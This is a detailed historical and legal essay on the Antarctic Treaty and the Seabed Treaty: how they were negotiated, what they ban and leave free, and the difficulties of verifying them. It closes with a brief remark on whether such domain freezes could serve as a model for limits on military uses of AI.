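# Keeping weapons out of Antarctica and off the seabed: the 1959 and 1971 treaties and their use as a model for AI

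## The two treaties and the places they cover

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 are Cold War agreements that each keep weapons out of a particular place. The first reserves the whole area south of 60° South for peaceful purposes. The second bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a coastal belt 12 nautical miles (about 22 km) wide. Both remain in force, and the United States and Russia are parties to them.

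The best-known US-Soviet arms agreements capped or cut arsenals that the two sides had already built. Governments signed the Antarctic and seabed treaties before any state had stationed the forbidden weapons in either place, which makes each treaty a domain freeze. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit, is another. The historian Ryan Musto notes in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (2019) that the space treaty's bans on bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests repeat the Antarctic wording almost exactly.

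### Antarctica in the 1950s

Antarctica has no native population, and in the 1950s it had no government that everyone accepted. Seven states claimed parts of it: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Most of the claims were wedges running from the coast to the South Pole. The British, Argentine and Chilean wedges overlapped substantially, and all three included the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. One large stretch facing the Pacific was unclaimed.

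Three states disputed the Antarctic Peninsula. The United States and the Soviet Union, the world's two strongest military powers, recognised none of the seven claims and made none of their own, but each maintained that it had a right to claim any part of the continent later.

Science still gave these governments a reason to work together. The International Geophysical Year, a programme of coordinated research on the Earth, ran for eighteen months, from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958. Scientists from twelve countries took part in Antarctica: the seven claimants plus Belgium, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States. They paid little attention to the territorial claims. The Soviet Union built stations inside the sector that Australia claimed, and the United States built one at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference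 page *Antarctic Treaty*, all twelve countries judged the programme a success, and this led to the drafting of a treaty in Washington. The twelve governments signed it on 1 December 1959.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty froze existing territorial claims. A state can join without giving up its own claim or recognizing anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does in Antarctica counts for or against any claim. A country can therefore run a station in a disputed area for sixty years and come no closer to legal title. This removes one common reason for sending soldiers to hold remote land, and it lets rivals visit each other's sectors without appearing to recognize the claims to them.

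None of the seven claimant states has since renounced its claim. The freeze on claims binds only states that have joined the treaty, and Iran has not. In February 2024, according to NTI, the commander of Iran's navy asserted that Iran had property rights in Antarctica and was preparing scientific and military projects there.

### The seabed in the 1960s

The ocean floor raised a different problem, because it was unclear where national control stopped. A coastal state is sovereign in its territorial sea, the strip of water along its coast, although foreign ships may pass through peacefully. The high seas lie beyond any state's control and are open to all ships. The continental shelf is the shallow extension of the land under the sea, and the coastal state has rights over its oil, gas and minerals even where the water above is high seas.

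In the 1960s governments disagreed about the width of the territorial sea and the extent of the continental shelf. The United States claimed a territorial sea of three miles, while some countries claimed up to 200 miles, according to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, an account hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The limit of the shelf was even less definite. A 1958 convention gave coastal states rights over the shelf down to a water depth of 200 metres, or further out wherever the depth allowed them to exploit the resources, so the limit moved seaward as drilling improved.

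The technology was also improving quickly. Advances in oceanography and growing interest in the untapped resources of the deep seabed led governments to worry that unclear rules would cause conflict and that some state would use the seabed as a new site for military installations, including ones that could launch nuclear weapons. In August 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, put forward a proposal on the subject, and that December the General Assembly set up a committee to study how to reserve the seabed for peaceful purposes. A separate disarmament conference in Geneva took up the weapons questions and produced the treaty.

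The drafters handled the legal confusion much as their predecessors had handled Antarctic sovereignty. They set a boundary for the treaty's own purposes and left the larger dispute unresolved. The 12-mile zone marks where the ban begins without settling how much sea a country owns. Under Article IV of the Seabed Treaty, nothing in the text supports or damages any party's position on the law of the sea.

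Some coastal states wanted this on the record anyway. The US Department of State's *Status of the Seabed Disarmament Treaty* reproduces the long declaration Argentina made when it signed, which insisted that a disarmament text could not affect questions about the territorial sea and the continental shelf. India went further when it joined in 1973. The *UK Depositary Status List*, published by the UK Government, records India's assertion that other countries cannot use its continental shelf for any military purpose, and that it may remove or destroy any device it finds there. The treaty contains no such rule. On this point, India did not accept quite the same terms as the United States and the Soviet Union, although the list of parties alone does not show the difference.

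### The treaties side by side

Most of the entries below come from *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), the treaty list in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The steps for checking the seabed come from FAS, and the Antarctic membership figures come from NTI.

| | Antarctic Treaty | Seabed Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 1 December 1959, Washington | 11 February 1971, London, Moscow and Washington |
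| Entry into force | 23 June 1961 | 18 May 1972 |
| Area | Everything south of 60° South | Seabed, ocean floor and the ground beneath, beyond the 12-mile zone |
| Ban | Any military measure, including bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests; also nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste | Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, plus installations specifically designed to store, test or use them |
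| Who may check | Consultative Parties, by inspection of any station or installation at any time | Any party, by observation from outside; if doubts remain, consultation, then cooperative action, then the UN Security Council |
| Decisions | Consensus of the Consultative Parties at a yearly meeting | No regular meeting; review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989, and ten parties can request another |
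| Parties | 57 in 2024, of which 29 are Consultative Parties | 95 in January 2023, counting Taiwan |

A Consultative Party is a state that can vote on Antarctic decisions and send inspectors. The twelve original signatories have that status permanently. Later members earn it by doing substantial research on the continent, for instance by building a station or sending an expedition, and 17 have done so. As of 2024, the other 28 parties had accepted the rules but had no vote on them. The Seabed Treaty does not reserve special status for some of its parties, but they also have much less to decide, and they have not held a review conference since 1989.

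The Antarctic Treaty also includes more of the nine states that have nuclear weapons. Only Israel is outside it, though Pakistan and North Korea are members without a vote. France, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined the Seabed Treaty. France had abstained when the General Assembly approved the text in December 1970. Their absence leaves an obvious gap in the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons, although it does bind the two states with by far the largest arsenals and the largest submarine fleets.

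Published counts of the parties to the Seabed Treaty differ, mostly because the treaty has three depositaries, the governments that keep a treaty's original text and record who joins. A state can submit its documents to any of the three, which are Britain, Russia and the United States. The Antarctic Treaty has only one depositary, the United States. The US Department of State lists 76 parties to the Seabed Treaty and warns that its list covers only actions taken in Washington. The UK Government's list covers only those taken in London. Algeria is on the American list but not the British one, the Philippines is on the British list but not the American one, and Cuba is on neither, presumably because it joined in Moscow.

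Combined lists are also incomplete. The entry *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 90 existing states as bound. It omits Algeria and Guatemala, whose papers Washington holds, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, whose notice London holds. SIPRI includes those three but omits Croatia, which the Dutch database has. SIPRI also counts Taiwan, whose ratification the Chinese government calls void. Without Taiwan, its total falls to 94, probably the source of that often-repeated number. A sensible count is about 95. A separate NTI page on the Seabed Treaty gives 169, almost certainly by mistake, since a United Nations table shows exactly 169 parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

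### Terms that recur

Demilitarisation bans all military measures in a place, while denuclearisation bans only nuclear weapons. Antarctica is both demilitarised and denuclearised, and Musto calls it the first and only demilitarised continent and the first denuclearised zone in the world. The seabed beyond the 12-mile zone is denuclearised but not demilitarised, though its treaty also bans other weapons of mass destruction. A navy can fix microphones to the ocean floor there to listen for submarines without breaking any rule. It could not set up a surveillance post in Antarctica, but it could send sailors and aircraft to supply a research station, because the Antarctic Treaty allows military personnel and equipment to support science or any other peaceful purpose.

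Weapons of mass destruction, in the usual diplomatic sense, are nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The term does not cover torpedoes or naval mines with conventional explosives, however many people they kill.

Even the Antarctic ban has limits at sea. The treaty area includes much of the Southern Ocean, but the treaty preserves the freedoms of the high seas there. Musto points out that this permits nuclear transit, so a submarine carrying nuclear missiles may lawfully cross the waters around Antarctica.

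Verification means finding out whether other parties are keeping their promises. The most intrusive form is inspection, in which another state's observers enter a site and look at its buildings, equipment and cargo. Observation means watching from outside without interfering, as when one ship follows another's work from a distance. States also rely on their own satellites, sensors and ships, which diplomats call national technical means. A country can use these without permission, but only a few countries own good ones, and the smaller states that negotiated the Seabed Treaty doubted whether they could detect a violation by themselves.

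All of these methods have trouble with dual-use equipment, which serves civilian and military purposes equally well. A satellite ground station in Antarctica is the standard example. The dish that collects climate data can also receive images of warships, and an inspector may see nothing that distinguishes the two uses. A missile is much easier to identify because it has no plausible civilian use.

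### What the record leaves open

There is no public evidence that any state has ever put a nuclear weapon in Antarctica or on the seabed. The treaties may be the reason, or it may be that no government much wanted to put weapons there, in which case states gave up little by signing and the treaties changed little. If the second explanation is right, the two treaties are a poor guide for anyone hoping to stop a weapon that states do want.

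People have been trying to copy the Antarctic model since the year the treaty was signed, with uneven results. An American editorial proposed extending it to the Arctic in late 1959. Musto thinks it suits the Arctic poorly, because that region includes Russian and American territory and nuclear submarines have patrolled its waters for decades, whereas the Antarctic Treaty kept weapons out of a continent that had none. Latin American diplomats, who banned nuclear weapons from their own populated region in 1967, dismissed the Antarctic precedent as a treaty about an area "of eternal snow".

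AI resembles the places these treaties cover even less than the Arctic does. It is not a place, and companies and armed forces already use it every day. If the approach can work for AI at all, it would have to apply to a particular use that no state has yet adopted. Whether governments would agree to such a limit and keep to it depends a good deal on what made them agree in 1959 and 1971.

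## Why governments agreed before weapons arrived

American records of the period only partly support the common explanation that both treaties required governments to give up nothing because nobody wanted weapons in either place. Senior American officials did doubt that their own forces needed Antarctica, but they worried about what the Soviet Union might do there. In both negotiations, the United States also fought to keep particular activities of its own.

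### Armed men on the ice

Armed forces were active in Antarctica well before 1959, because navies had the ships and aircraft to get there. In the southern summer of 1946–47 the US Navy sent 13 ships and about 4,700 men on Operation Highjump, partly to train crews and test equipment in polar conditions. The three states that claimed the Antarctic Peninsula used their navies to back up their claims. In February 1952 a British party landed at Hope Bay, near the tip of the peninsula, to rebuild a base that had burned down, and Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over their heads. Nobody was hurt, and the British returned under naval escort. The Argentine government said that its local commander had exceeded his orders.

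The Hope Bay clash was a quarrel over land and involved only a few sailors. Nuclear weapons entered the discussion through rumour. Musto's *Cold Calculations* (2018), a study based on archives in several countries, goes back to 1954, when *New York Times* science editor Walter Sullivan described Antarctica as a desirable test site. Nobody lived there, the snow would preserve traces of the blast for study, and Soviet air sampling might miss the test. In February 1955 a Soviet newspaper suggested that the United States had this in mind. By March many people in Santiago believed that the Americans had built a bomb too powerful to test anywhere else.

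In February 1956 India proposed banning nuclear explosions in Antarctica, although no government was planning a test there. The ban was part of a wider plan to put the continent under international control. Indian officials feared that a blast might dislodge the ice cap and stop the monsoon. American officials thought this fear had no scientific basis, and they disliked the wider plan because it threatened their allies' territorial claims. They told India privately that they had no plans to test there "at present", and they knew how weak that assurance sounded. The states with territorial claims pressed India to drop the proposal, and it never reached the UN General Assembly.

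### What Washington feared

Antarctica was a low priority for the American government in June 1957. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), President Dwight Eisenhower said at the meeting that the country would probably need no permanent stations there once the International Geophysical Year ended. The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, saw no need for the government to spend money on science there if it did not want to, and the Secretary of Defense complained about the cost. The plan was to announce a formal American claim once the scientific programme was over.

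Two developments changed this. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead between continents. Meanwhile Soviet scientists were building stations across Antarctica, including one at its hardest point to reach, and showed no sign of leaving.

The American armed forces and the State Department disagreed about whether to put Antarctica under international control. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records their argument that January. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed international control and wanted the United States to claim as much territory as it could. One general proposed applying the Monroe Doctrine, the old American policy of keeping outside powers out of the Western Hemisphere, but Paul Daniels,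 the State Department's adviser on Antarctica, pointed out that much of Antarctica lies in the Eastern Hemisphere. Daniels argued that the Soviet stations would stay whatever Washington did, and that an international regime would at least let Americans see what went on inside them. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, answered that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, did not keep its agreements.

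The dispute reached Eisenhower at a meeting on 6 March. The minutes are the closest thing to a test of the claim that nobody wanted Antarctica for military purposes. According to the National Security Council (1958), Dulles told his colleagues that everyone agreed there was no likelihood of military use in the near future. Burke, who opposed the treaty policy, doubted that bases there were practicable at all. But Dulles was thinking about the next twenty years or more. He compared the continent with Alaska, which had seemed of little value when the United States bought it but later became militarily important. He had at first wanted to shut the Soviet Union out and claim wide areas, but changed his mind because he saw no way to remove the Soviets without force.

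The common claim therefore describes fairly well what American officials thought about their own forces, but it leaves out their fear of Soviet ones. Herman Phleger, the lawyer who led the American delegation in 1959, later recalled that missiles with a range of 2,500 miles could threaten southern Africa, South America, Australia and New Zealand from Antarctic bases. Australia had raised the same worry earlier. Nobody in the January and March meetings cited evidence of a Soviet plan, and Dulles and Daniels based their arguments on what Soviet stations might one day become.

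### The terms of the Antarctic bargain

The State Department won the argument, and in the spring of 1958 the United States invited the other eleven countries to negotiate. Territory was the first difficulty. Daniels had told the Joint Chiefs that a very broad American claim would start quarrels with friendly governments, and Dulles expected it to set off rival claims at once. Article IV froze territorial claims, so the United States could keep whatever rights it believed it had without announcing them in competition with the Soviet Union or offending an ally.

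Argentina and Chile found the freeze harder to accept because they regarded their sectors as national territory and expected the treaty to weaken their hold on them. They asked for a treaty lasting only ten years, as Musto recounts in Americas Quarterly's *Argentina, Chile and the Antarctic Treaty That Eased Cold War Tensions*. The delegations settled on 30 years, after which any Consultative Party could call a conference to review the treaty.

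The treaty opened every area of the continent to observers at any time, which answered the objection that the Soviet Union would cheat. At the March meeting, the Acting Secretary of Defense, Donald Quarles, had urged his colleagues not to seek any agreement with the Soviets that could not be enforced, and Eisenhower had foreseen a "very tough inspection problem". An unsigned paper in Phleger's files, which seems to have been written for the ratification debate of 1960, called the controls "foolproof". That was an overstatement, but it shows how the State Department meant to defend the treaty at home.

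The Defense Department agreed to a demilitarised Antarctica only because it expected a great propaganda gain, according to General Robert Cutler, who had been Eisenhower's national security adviser. The State Department also wanted to limit what communist China might do there. The negotiation took place outside the United Nations partly to keep the non-aligned and most of the communist states from having a say. These aims make the treaty look more like a move in the Cold War than a pause in it, though US-Soviet relations were improving when the delegates met. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had visited the United States in September 1959, and Western diplomats found the Soviet delegation unusually friendly.

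### Argentina and the nuclear clause

All twelve delegations agreed from the start that the ban on military measures covered nuclear weapons tests, but they disagreed about nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. In the late 1950s some American scientists believed that nuclear blasts could dig canals and harbours, release minerals and help with research. The US Atomic Energy Commission had set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to study these uses.

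On 19 October 1959, four days into the Washington conference, the Argentine delegate Adolfo Scilingo unexpectedly proposed banning all nuclear explosions, saying that fallout would endanger the Southern Hemisphere. Phleger replied that the question was worldwide and belonged in the test ban talks then under way in Geneva, and that a ban would contradict the treaty's promise of free scientific research. Britain, France and, for the moment, the Soviet Union sided with Phleger, and Argentina withdrew the proposal the next day.

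The southern delegations continued to object to nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Australia said that winds would carry the fallout over its cities, although it had allowed Britain to test nuclear weapons on Australian soil. Chile thought it contradictory to reserve a continent for peace while allowing explosions there that might kill people nearby. On 28 October Argentina and Australia proposed a compromise that would allow an explosion after notice and consultation. The United States accepted because consultation gave no country a veto.

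Only the Soviet delegation objected. It now held that the treaty should either ban all nuclear explosions or say nothing about them, because no inspector could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. Phleger reported to Washington in early November, in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, that Argentina, Chile and New Zealand also preferred a complete ban. They had settled for consultation because they thought it was the most they could get. The American compromise had support only as long as no influential country offered these states the ban they wanted, and the Soviet Union had just done so.

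Politics in Buenos Aires then left Argentina no room to compromise. President Arturo Frondizi had told an American diplomat that consultation would satisfy him. His foreign ministry disagreed and pointed to public anger over Operation Argus, a series of American nuclear tests over the South Atlantic the year before. American officials suspected the ministry of stirring up that anger ahead of local elections in March. On 10 November the Argentine Congress passed a resolution against any nuclear explosion in Antarctica, and the next day Argentina's delegation in Washington called for a permanent ban.

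The State Department began to question its position. Its officials realised rather late that the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown any special interest in Antarctic explosions, and that the treaty would in any case bar the Defense Department from conducting them. Project Plowshare had no plans for the continent. On 24 November Phleger accepted a ban on nuclear explosions and on the disposal of radioactive waste, and said he did so only to obtain a treaty. The Soviet delegation then raised new objections to a clause that would let a later international agreement on nuclear energy take precedence. It gave way after finding that the other eleven delegations all opposed it, and the conference settled the text on 28 November, three days before the signing.

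Musto writes that Argentina did more than any other delegation to secure the ban. In *Cold Calculations* he finds that shifts in the Soviet position did the most to move the United States. The two findings are compatible, because without Argentina the conference would probably have left peaceful explosions out of the text, as Washington wished, and without the Soviet refusal to accept consultation Argentina would probably have settled for much less. The Soviet motive is less clear. British diplomats guessed that Moscow feared an American weapons test disguised as science, while Phleger suspected that it was looking for an advantage in the Geneva talks.

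### An exception that became a precedent

The United States did not want its concession in Antarctica to be repeated elsewhere. It had rejected Soviet-bloc proposals for nuclear-weapon-free zones in Central Europe and the Balkans, because the Western allies relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. Burke had warned the National Security Council that Moscow might ask to apply the Antarctic scheme to other regions. By mid-November 1959 the State Department had concluded that a ban on an uninhabited continent would not affect nuclear weapons in populated regions. The Defense Department also set a condition that the treaty must not create a precedent for outer space.

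*Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019), also by Musto, finds that American officials first justified the Antarctic terms as an isolated case, but that the idea of using them elsewhere quickly gained support. In June 1960 Phleger told the Senate that the treaty was a precedent for disarmament and for the law of space. He was answering Senator Clair Engle, who thought it unwise to give up a remote test site and a chance to open harbours or melt ice with nuclear explosives. In May 1962 the American delegation in Geneva cited the Antarctic rules as a possible model for nuclear activities in space, and the Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967.

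In negotiations over space and the seabed, the United States and the Soviet Union each used the Antarctic Treaty as a precedent for the terms that suited it. For space, the United States asked for inspection as free as in Antarctica, but the Soviet Union argued successfully that visits needed advance approval for safety. For the seabed, the Soviet Union asked for complete demilitarisation, as in Antarctica, and the United States refused.

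### Rival drafts for the seabed

The seabed negotiation began with an August 1967 proposal by Arvid Pardo of Malta, a small state. On 1 November he gave a long speech at the United Nations in support of it. He warned that the technically advanced countries could arm the ocean floor and divide it among themselves, and he asked governments to treat it as the common heritage of mankind. The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva took up the weapons questions.

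That body had a crowded agenda and had achieved little. On 12 March 1969, Gerard Smith, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote to the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that the seabed was the only item there that looked negotiable (Smith, 1969, *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*). He asked for permission to propose a ban on placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor. The White House let him show interest but not submit a text. In his message of 18 March, President Richard Nixon asked only for discussion of the factors that an agreement would need to take into account. He presented the idea as following the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties and said that such a ban would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start".

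The Soviet Union submitted a complete draft on the same day, while the United States had only general remarks to offer. The Soviet draft would have banned every military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles from the coast and opened all installations there to the other parties, provided that they opened their own. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin of the National Security Council* told Kissinger in April that the Soviet draft was unacceptable and that Smith's agency saw an American draft as the only effective response. The agency wanted it submitted before the Geneva session ended around 22 May.

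The Americans submitted their draft on 22 May. It banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and the ban began three miles from the coast, at the edge of the American territorial sea. The American and Soviet governments then negotiated privately, and Washington consulted its NATO allies. On 7 October 1969 they presented a joint draft, which they revised three times after criticism from other states. The final text has the narrow American ban and the 12-mile line of the Soviet draft.

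The General Assembly approved the seabed treaty in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. The three Latin American countries claimed waters out to 200 miles, so they had reason to distrust any treaty that drew a line at 12 miles.

### Microphones and missiles

The United States publicly defended a narrow ban on the grounds that it could be verified. It argued that any structure able to handle nuclear weapons would be large and hard to build in secret. It also argued that no state would break the treaty to install only one or two weapons, so a violation would involve many, and other states would notice. A ban on all military equipment, in its view, would also cover small objects scattered over an enormous area, which would be nearly impossible to check.

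The United States also wanted to keep the lines of underwater microphones that its navy had been laying on the ocean floor since the 1950s to track Soviet submarines, a network known as SOSUS. According to FAS, the Soviet draft would have outlawed such systems, and the United States regarded them as essential to its defence.

The public argument and the military interest led to the same narrow ban, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. Six days before the Soviet draft appeared, Smith had asked for a ban limited to weapons of mass destruction, so the narrow scope was not only a reaction to that draft. The microphones probably explain why the United States would not widen its offer. It had accepted a ban on all military measures in Antarctica, with open inspection, but under the similar Soviet draft for the seabed, foreign observers could have asked to visit the American arrays. The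 United States replied that the seabed, unlike the Moon, was already full of claims and activities. This was true, and the arrays were among those activities.

Moscow's motives are less well documented. Its proposal would have removed an American advantage in finding submarines while restricting its own navy very little, which may be the whole explanation. The proposal also let the Soviet Union present the more ambitious position to the non-aligned states.

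Both drafts would have banned missiles on the ocean floor, and the US Navy had shown some interest in related ideas. In its Hydra experiments of the early 1960s, it launched rockets that floated upright in the water. The Seabed Treaty would not have covered Hydra, which needed no installation on the bottom. A concept called Orca came closer to what the treaty forbids. It would have put missiles in capsules on the ocean floor, ready to float up and fire on command. Neither Hydra nor Orca went into service.

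The US Navy already had a better way to hide missiles at sea. Its Polaris submarines had been on patrol since 1960, and because they moved, they were harder to find than a missile capsule fixed to the ocean floor. The treaty did not restrict submarines, so the United States could give up seabed missiles and keep a better weapon that it already had in numbers. The Soviet Union was also building a large missile submarine fleet.

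### What each government thought it was giving up

The United States judged that it was giving up something in Antarctica, but not much. It gave up military bases, which its most senior naval officer thought impracticable, and peaceful nuclear explosions, which its atomic agency had not asked for. The Joint Chiefs still regretted losing territory they had hoped to claim. Britain had considered dumping radioactive waste in part of Antarctica but dropped the idea for the sake of Western unity. Argentina and Chile believed they were risking the most, because they were putting their claims on hold in a region close to home. The ban on nuclear explosions eased fears in both countries that freezing the claims had been a mistake. The Soviet Union had no programme of peaceful nuclear explosions until the mid-1960s, so the ban did not interrupt any work it was doing.

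In the 1971 seabed treaty, the two superpowers gave up a weapon that neither had deployed. The Soviet Union also dropped its demand for full demilitarisation in exchange for Article V's promise of further negotiations to prevent an arms race on the seabed. Most of the other signatories could not put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, and were concerned about their rights over the continental shelf and their ability to detect violations.

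In both cases, American officials expected the place to have little military value in the near term and worried about what a rival might do with it later. They also saw a chance to look constructive to other countries while giving up little. Both texts set aside a dispute over ownership, and the United States made sure that neither would interrupt what its armed forces were already doing. In January 1958 Daniels assured the Joint Chiefs that nobody intended demilitarisation to interfere with operations like those already under way in Antarctica, even though American military units were conducting them. Eleven years later, the American draft of the seabed treaty allowed the microphones already on the seabed to stay.

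## What each treaty forbids and what it leaves free

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty contains the assurance Daniels gave the Joint Chiefs. Its first paragraph reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans "any measures of a military nature". Its second lets governments use military personnel and equipment there for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. The US Navy could therefore keep supplying American stations but could not fortify them.

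### Antarctica: purpose decides

United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) gives three examples of the military measures it bans: building bases and fortifications, carrying out manoeuvres, and testing weapons. The words "such as" introduce the examples, so the list is open, and the ban also covers military measures that nobody imagined in 1959. The ban on testing applies to every type of weapon, even a new rifle. The article bans fortifications by name even though they are defensive, so a government cannot justify a military post by arguing that it threatens nobody.

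The Antarctic Treaty does not define "peaceful" or "military nature", and the use of the same military personnel and equipment can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. A naval aircraft may bring fuel to a research station, but if its crew used the flight to practise landing troops, that would be a prohibited manoeuvre.

Article VII supports this rule by requiring each party to tell the others in advance about any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring in, its expeditions, and the stations its nationals occupy. A government that sent an army unit without notice would break the treaty even if the soldiers only drilled ice cores.

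Under Article X the parties also promise to make appropriate efforts to see that "no one" acts against the treaty's purposes in Antarctica. That covers people from states that have not joined, such as Iran. The treaty cannot bind those states, and the efforts must be consistent with the UN Charter, so the parties can protest and apply diplomatic pressure but cannot simply use force.

### Nuclear explosions and radioactive waste

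Article V bans all nuclear explosions in Antarctica and the disposal of radioactive waste there. Article I already rules out weapons tests, so Article V extends the ban to explosions that governments might have called peaceful, which Argentina and the United States quarrelled over in 1959. Article V does not mention nuclear power, so a government could run a reactor at a research station if it took the waste away. It does not mention storing nuclear weapons either, but Article I forbids that as a military measure.

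Under a second paragraph, if all the Consultative Parties join a later international agreement on nuclear explosions or radioactive waste, its rules apply in Antarctica. In principle, such an agreement could loosen or tighten the Antarctic ban, but any Consultative Party can prevent either by not joining.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, shows how demanding the condition is. According to the US Marine Corps (2022) handbook on naval law, France and China are not parties to it. Both are Consultative Parties, so the paragraph does not apply. The 1963 treaty also permits underground tests, whereas Article V forbids all nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

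### The ocean south of 60° South

Article VI applies the treaty to everything south of 60° South, including the ice shelves (thick sheets of floating ice attached to the coast). In the open ocean within this area, the article preserves every state's rights on the high seas. According to the US Marine Corps handbook, this means the treaty does not limit navigation or overflight, even by warships and missile submarines.

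Article I bans military manoeuvres throughout the treaty area, but navies normally regard exercises on the high seas as one of their freedoms. The high-seas clause is broadly worded and probably protects a naval exercise far from land, though a government could argue that Article I forbids it.

It is also unclear where the high seas begin, because governments disagree about whether Antarctica has any coastal states with territorial seas, and Article IV prevents the treaty from settling the matter. But observers may inspect a ship where it stops to unload cargo or people, whoever owns the water.

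### The seabed: a weapon, a place and an act

The Seabed Treaty's preamble recognises a common interest in using the ocean floor for peaceful purposes, but the treaty has no general rule requiring peaceful use. According to NTI's *Seabed Treaty Text*, Article I forbids parties to "emplant or emplace" certain objects on or under the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone. A party breaches this ban only by placing a forbidden object in a forbidden area.

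The 1971 treaty forbids nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, and structures or launching installations "specifically designed" to store, test or use them. Even an empty nuclear missile silo on the ocean floor would therefore be illegal. This suited the American argument that large structures would reveal a violation.

The words "specifically designed" also create a gap. An oil platform or equipment vault that could hold a warhead is lawful if it was built for another purpose. Only the warhead would be illegal, and it would be much harder to find than a silo. The drafters had little choice but to include the words, because a ban on everything that might hold a weapon would have covered much of the offshore oil industry.

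The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction either, and NTI's *Seabed Treaty* notes some debate about whether chemical weapons qualify. The lack of a definition makes no difference for nuclear weapons, which were the reason for the treaty.

The seabed treaty forbids placement, so a party may design a seabed missile, build one and keep it in a warehouse on land. The word "emplace" easily fits a capsule anchored to the bottom, but it fits a craft that moves under its own power much less well. Parties also must not assist, encourage or induce any other state to do what Article I forbids. The United States, for example, could not pay France, which has not joined, to put missiles on the floor of the Atlantic.

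### Who is exempt inside the 12-mile zone

Article II takes its boundary from the 1958 Convention on the Territorial Sea and the Contiguous Zone. That convention let coastal states enforce customs and similar laws out to 12 miles from the baseline, which is normally the low-water line along the coast.

The ban also applies inside the zone, except that it does not bind the coastal state or cover the seabed under that state's territorial waters.

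The American coast in 1972, when the treaty took effect, shows how the exceptions work together. The United States claimed a three-mile territorial sea. Beyond 12 miles, no party, including the United States, could place a nuclear weapon on the seabed. Between three and 12 miles, the United States was the only party that could. Within three miles the treaty did not apply, so Britain could have placed a nuclear weapon there with American permission. Only American sovereignty kept out states without permission.

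The rule for territorial waters mattered because the United States kept nuclear weapons on the soil of several allies at the time. Under this rule, the Seabed Treaty left an ally as free to invite American weapons onto its nearby seabed as onto its land.

Since then most coastal states have adopted a territorial sea of 12 miles, which the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows. For them the middle belt has disappeared, so a coastal state's allies are now exempt, with its consent, across the whole zone rather than just the part nearest the shore. This change required no amendment to the Seabed Treaty. Claiming more than 12 miles does not extend the exemption, because both exceptions apply only inside the 12-mile zone. A country that claims 200 miles and joins the treaty is bound from the twelfth mile outwards.

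Few countries could use the coastal exemption, because most have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. Article IX of the Seabed Treaty also preserves obligations under treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones. Mexico, for example, belongs to the 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, so it may not put them on the seabed off its own coast. The exemption matters mainly to the parties that have nuclear weapons and to allies willing to host them.

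### What navies may still do on the ocean floor

Much military activity on the seabed remains outside the treaty, even beyond 12 miles:

- Conventional weapons, including mines and torpedoes fixed to the bottom. The US Marine Corps handbook describes the treaty as a ban on "nuclear weapons and mines", which might suggest that it covers every mine. The treaty does not mention mines, so it reaches only those with a nuclear charge or another weapon of mass destruction inside. Other laws of war limit how navies may use conventional mines.
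- Sensors, including the SOSUS microphones.
- Cables and pipelines, whether they serve an armed force or a telephone company.
- Nuclear weapons in the water above. A missile submarine may patrol over any part of the ocean floor that it could otherwise lawfully cross. The handbook also counts nuclear depth charges and torpedoes as outside the ban as long as nobody fixes them to the seabed.

Several governments denied that these omissions gave permission. When Canada ratified the treaty on 17 May 1972, it declared that the text gave no state a right to place other weapons on the ocean floor. It maintained that the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction was for exclusively peaceful purposes, and that only the coastal state could put conventional weapons on its continental shelf. It also reserved a right to remove any device it found on the Canadian shelf. Mexico made a similar declaration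 in 1984 that covered military equipment of every type.

The American replies, which the US Department of State reproduces, rest on a different view of the law of the sea. The United States agreed with Canada that the treaty left existing rights as they were. But in 1973 it told India that a coastal state's exclusive rights over its shelf covered only exploring and exploiting natural resources. In 1985 it accepted that no party could put nuclear weapons on Mexico's shelf, but it rejected Mexico's claim that it could keep out other military equipment. West Germany and Australia also objected to the Mexican declaration.

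The two sides agreed about what the Seabed Treaty bans but disagreed about whether a navy may put a microphone on another country's continental shelf. The treaty does not settle that question, and Article IV prevents either side from using the treaty as evidence. An American lawyer would rely on the freedoms of the high seas, and an Indian or Mexican lawyer on the rights of the coastal state.

### Two ways to draft a ban

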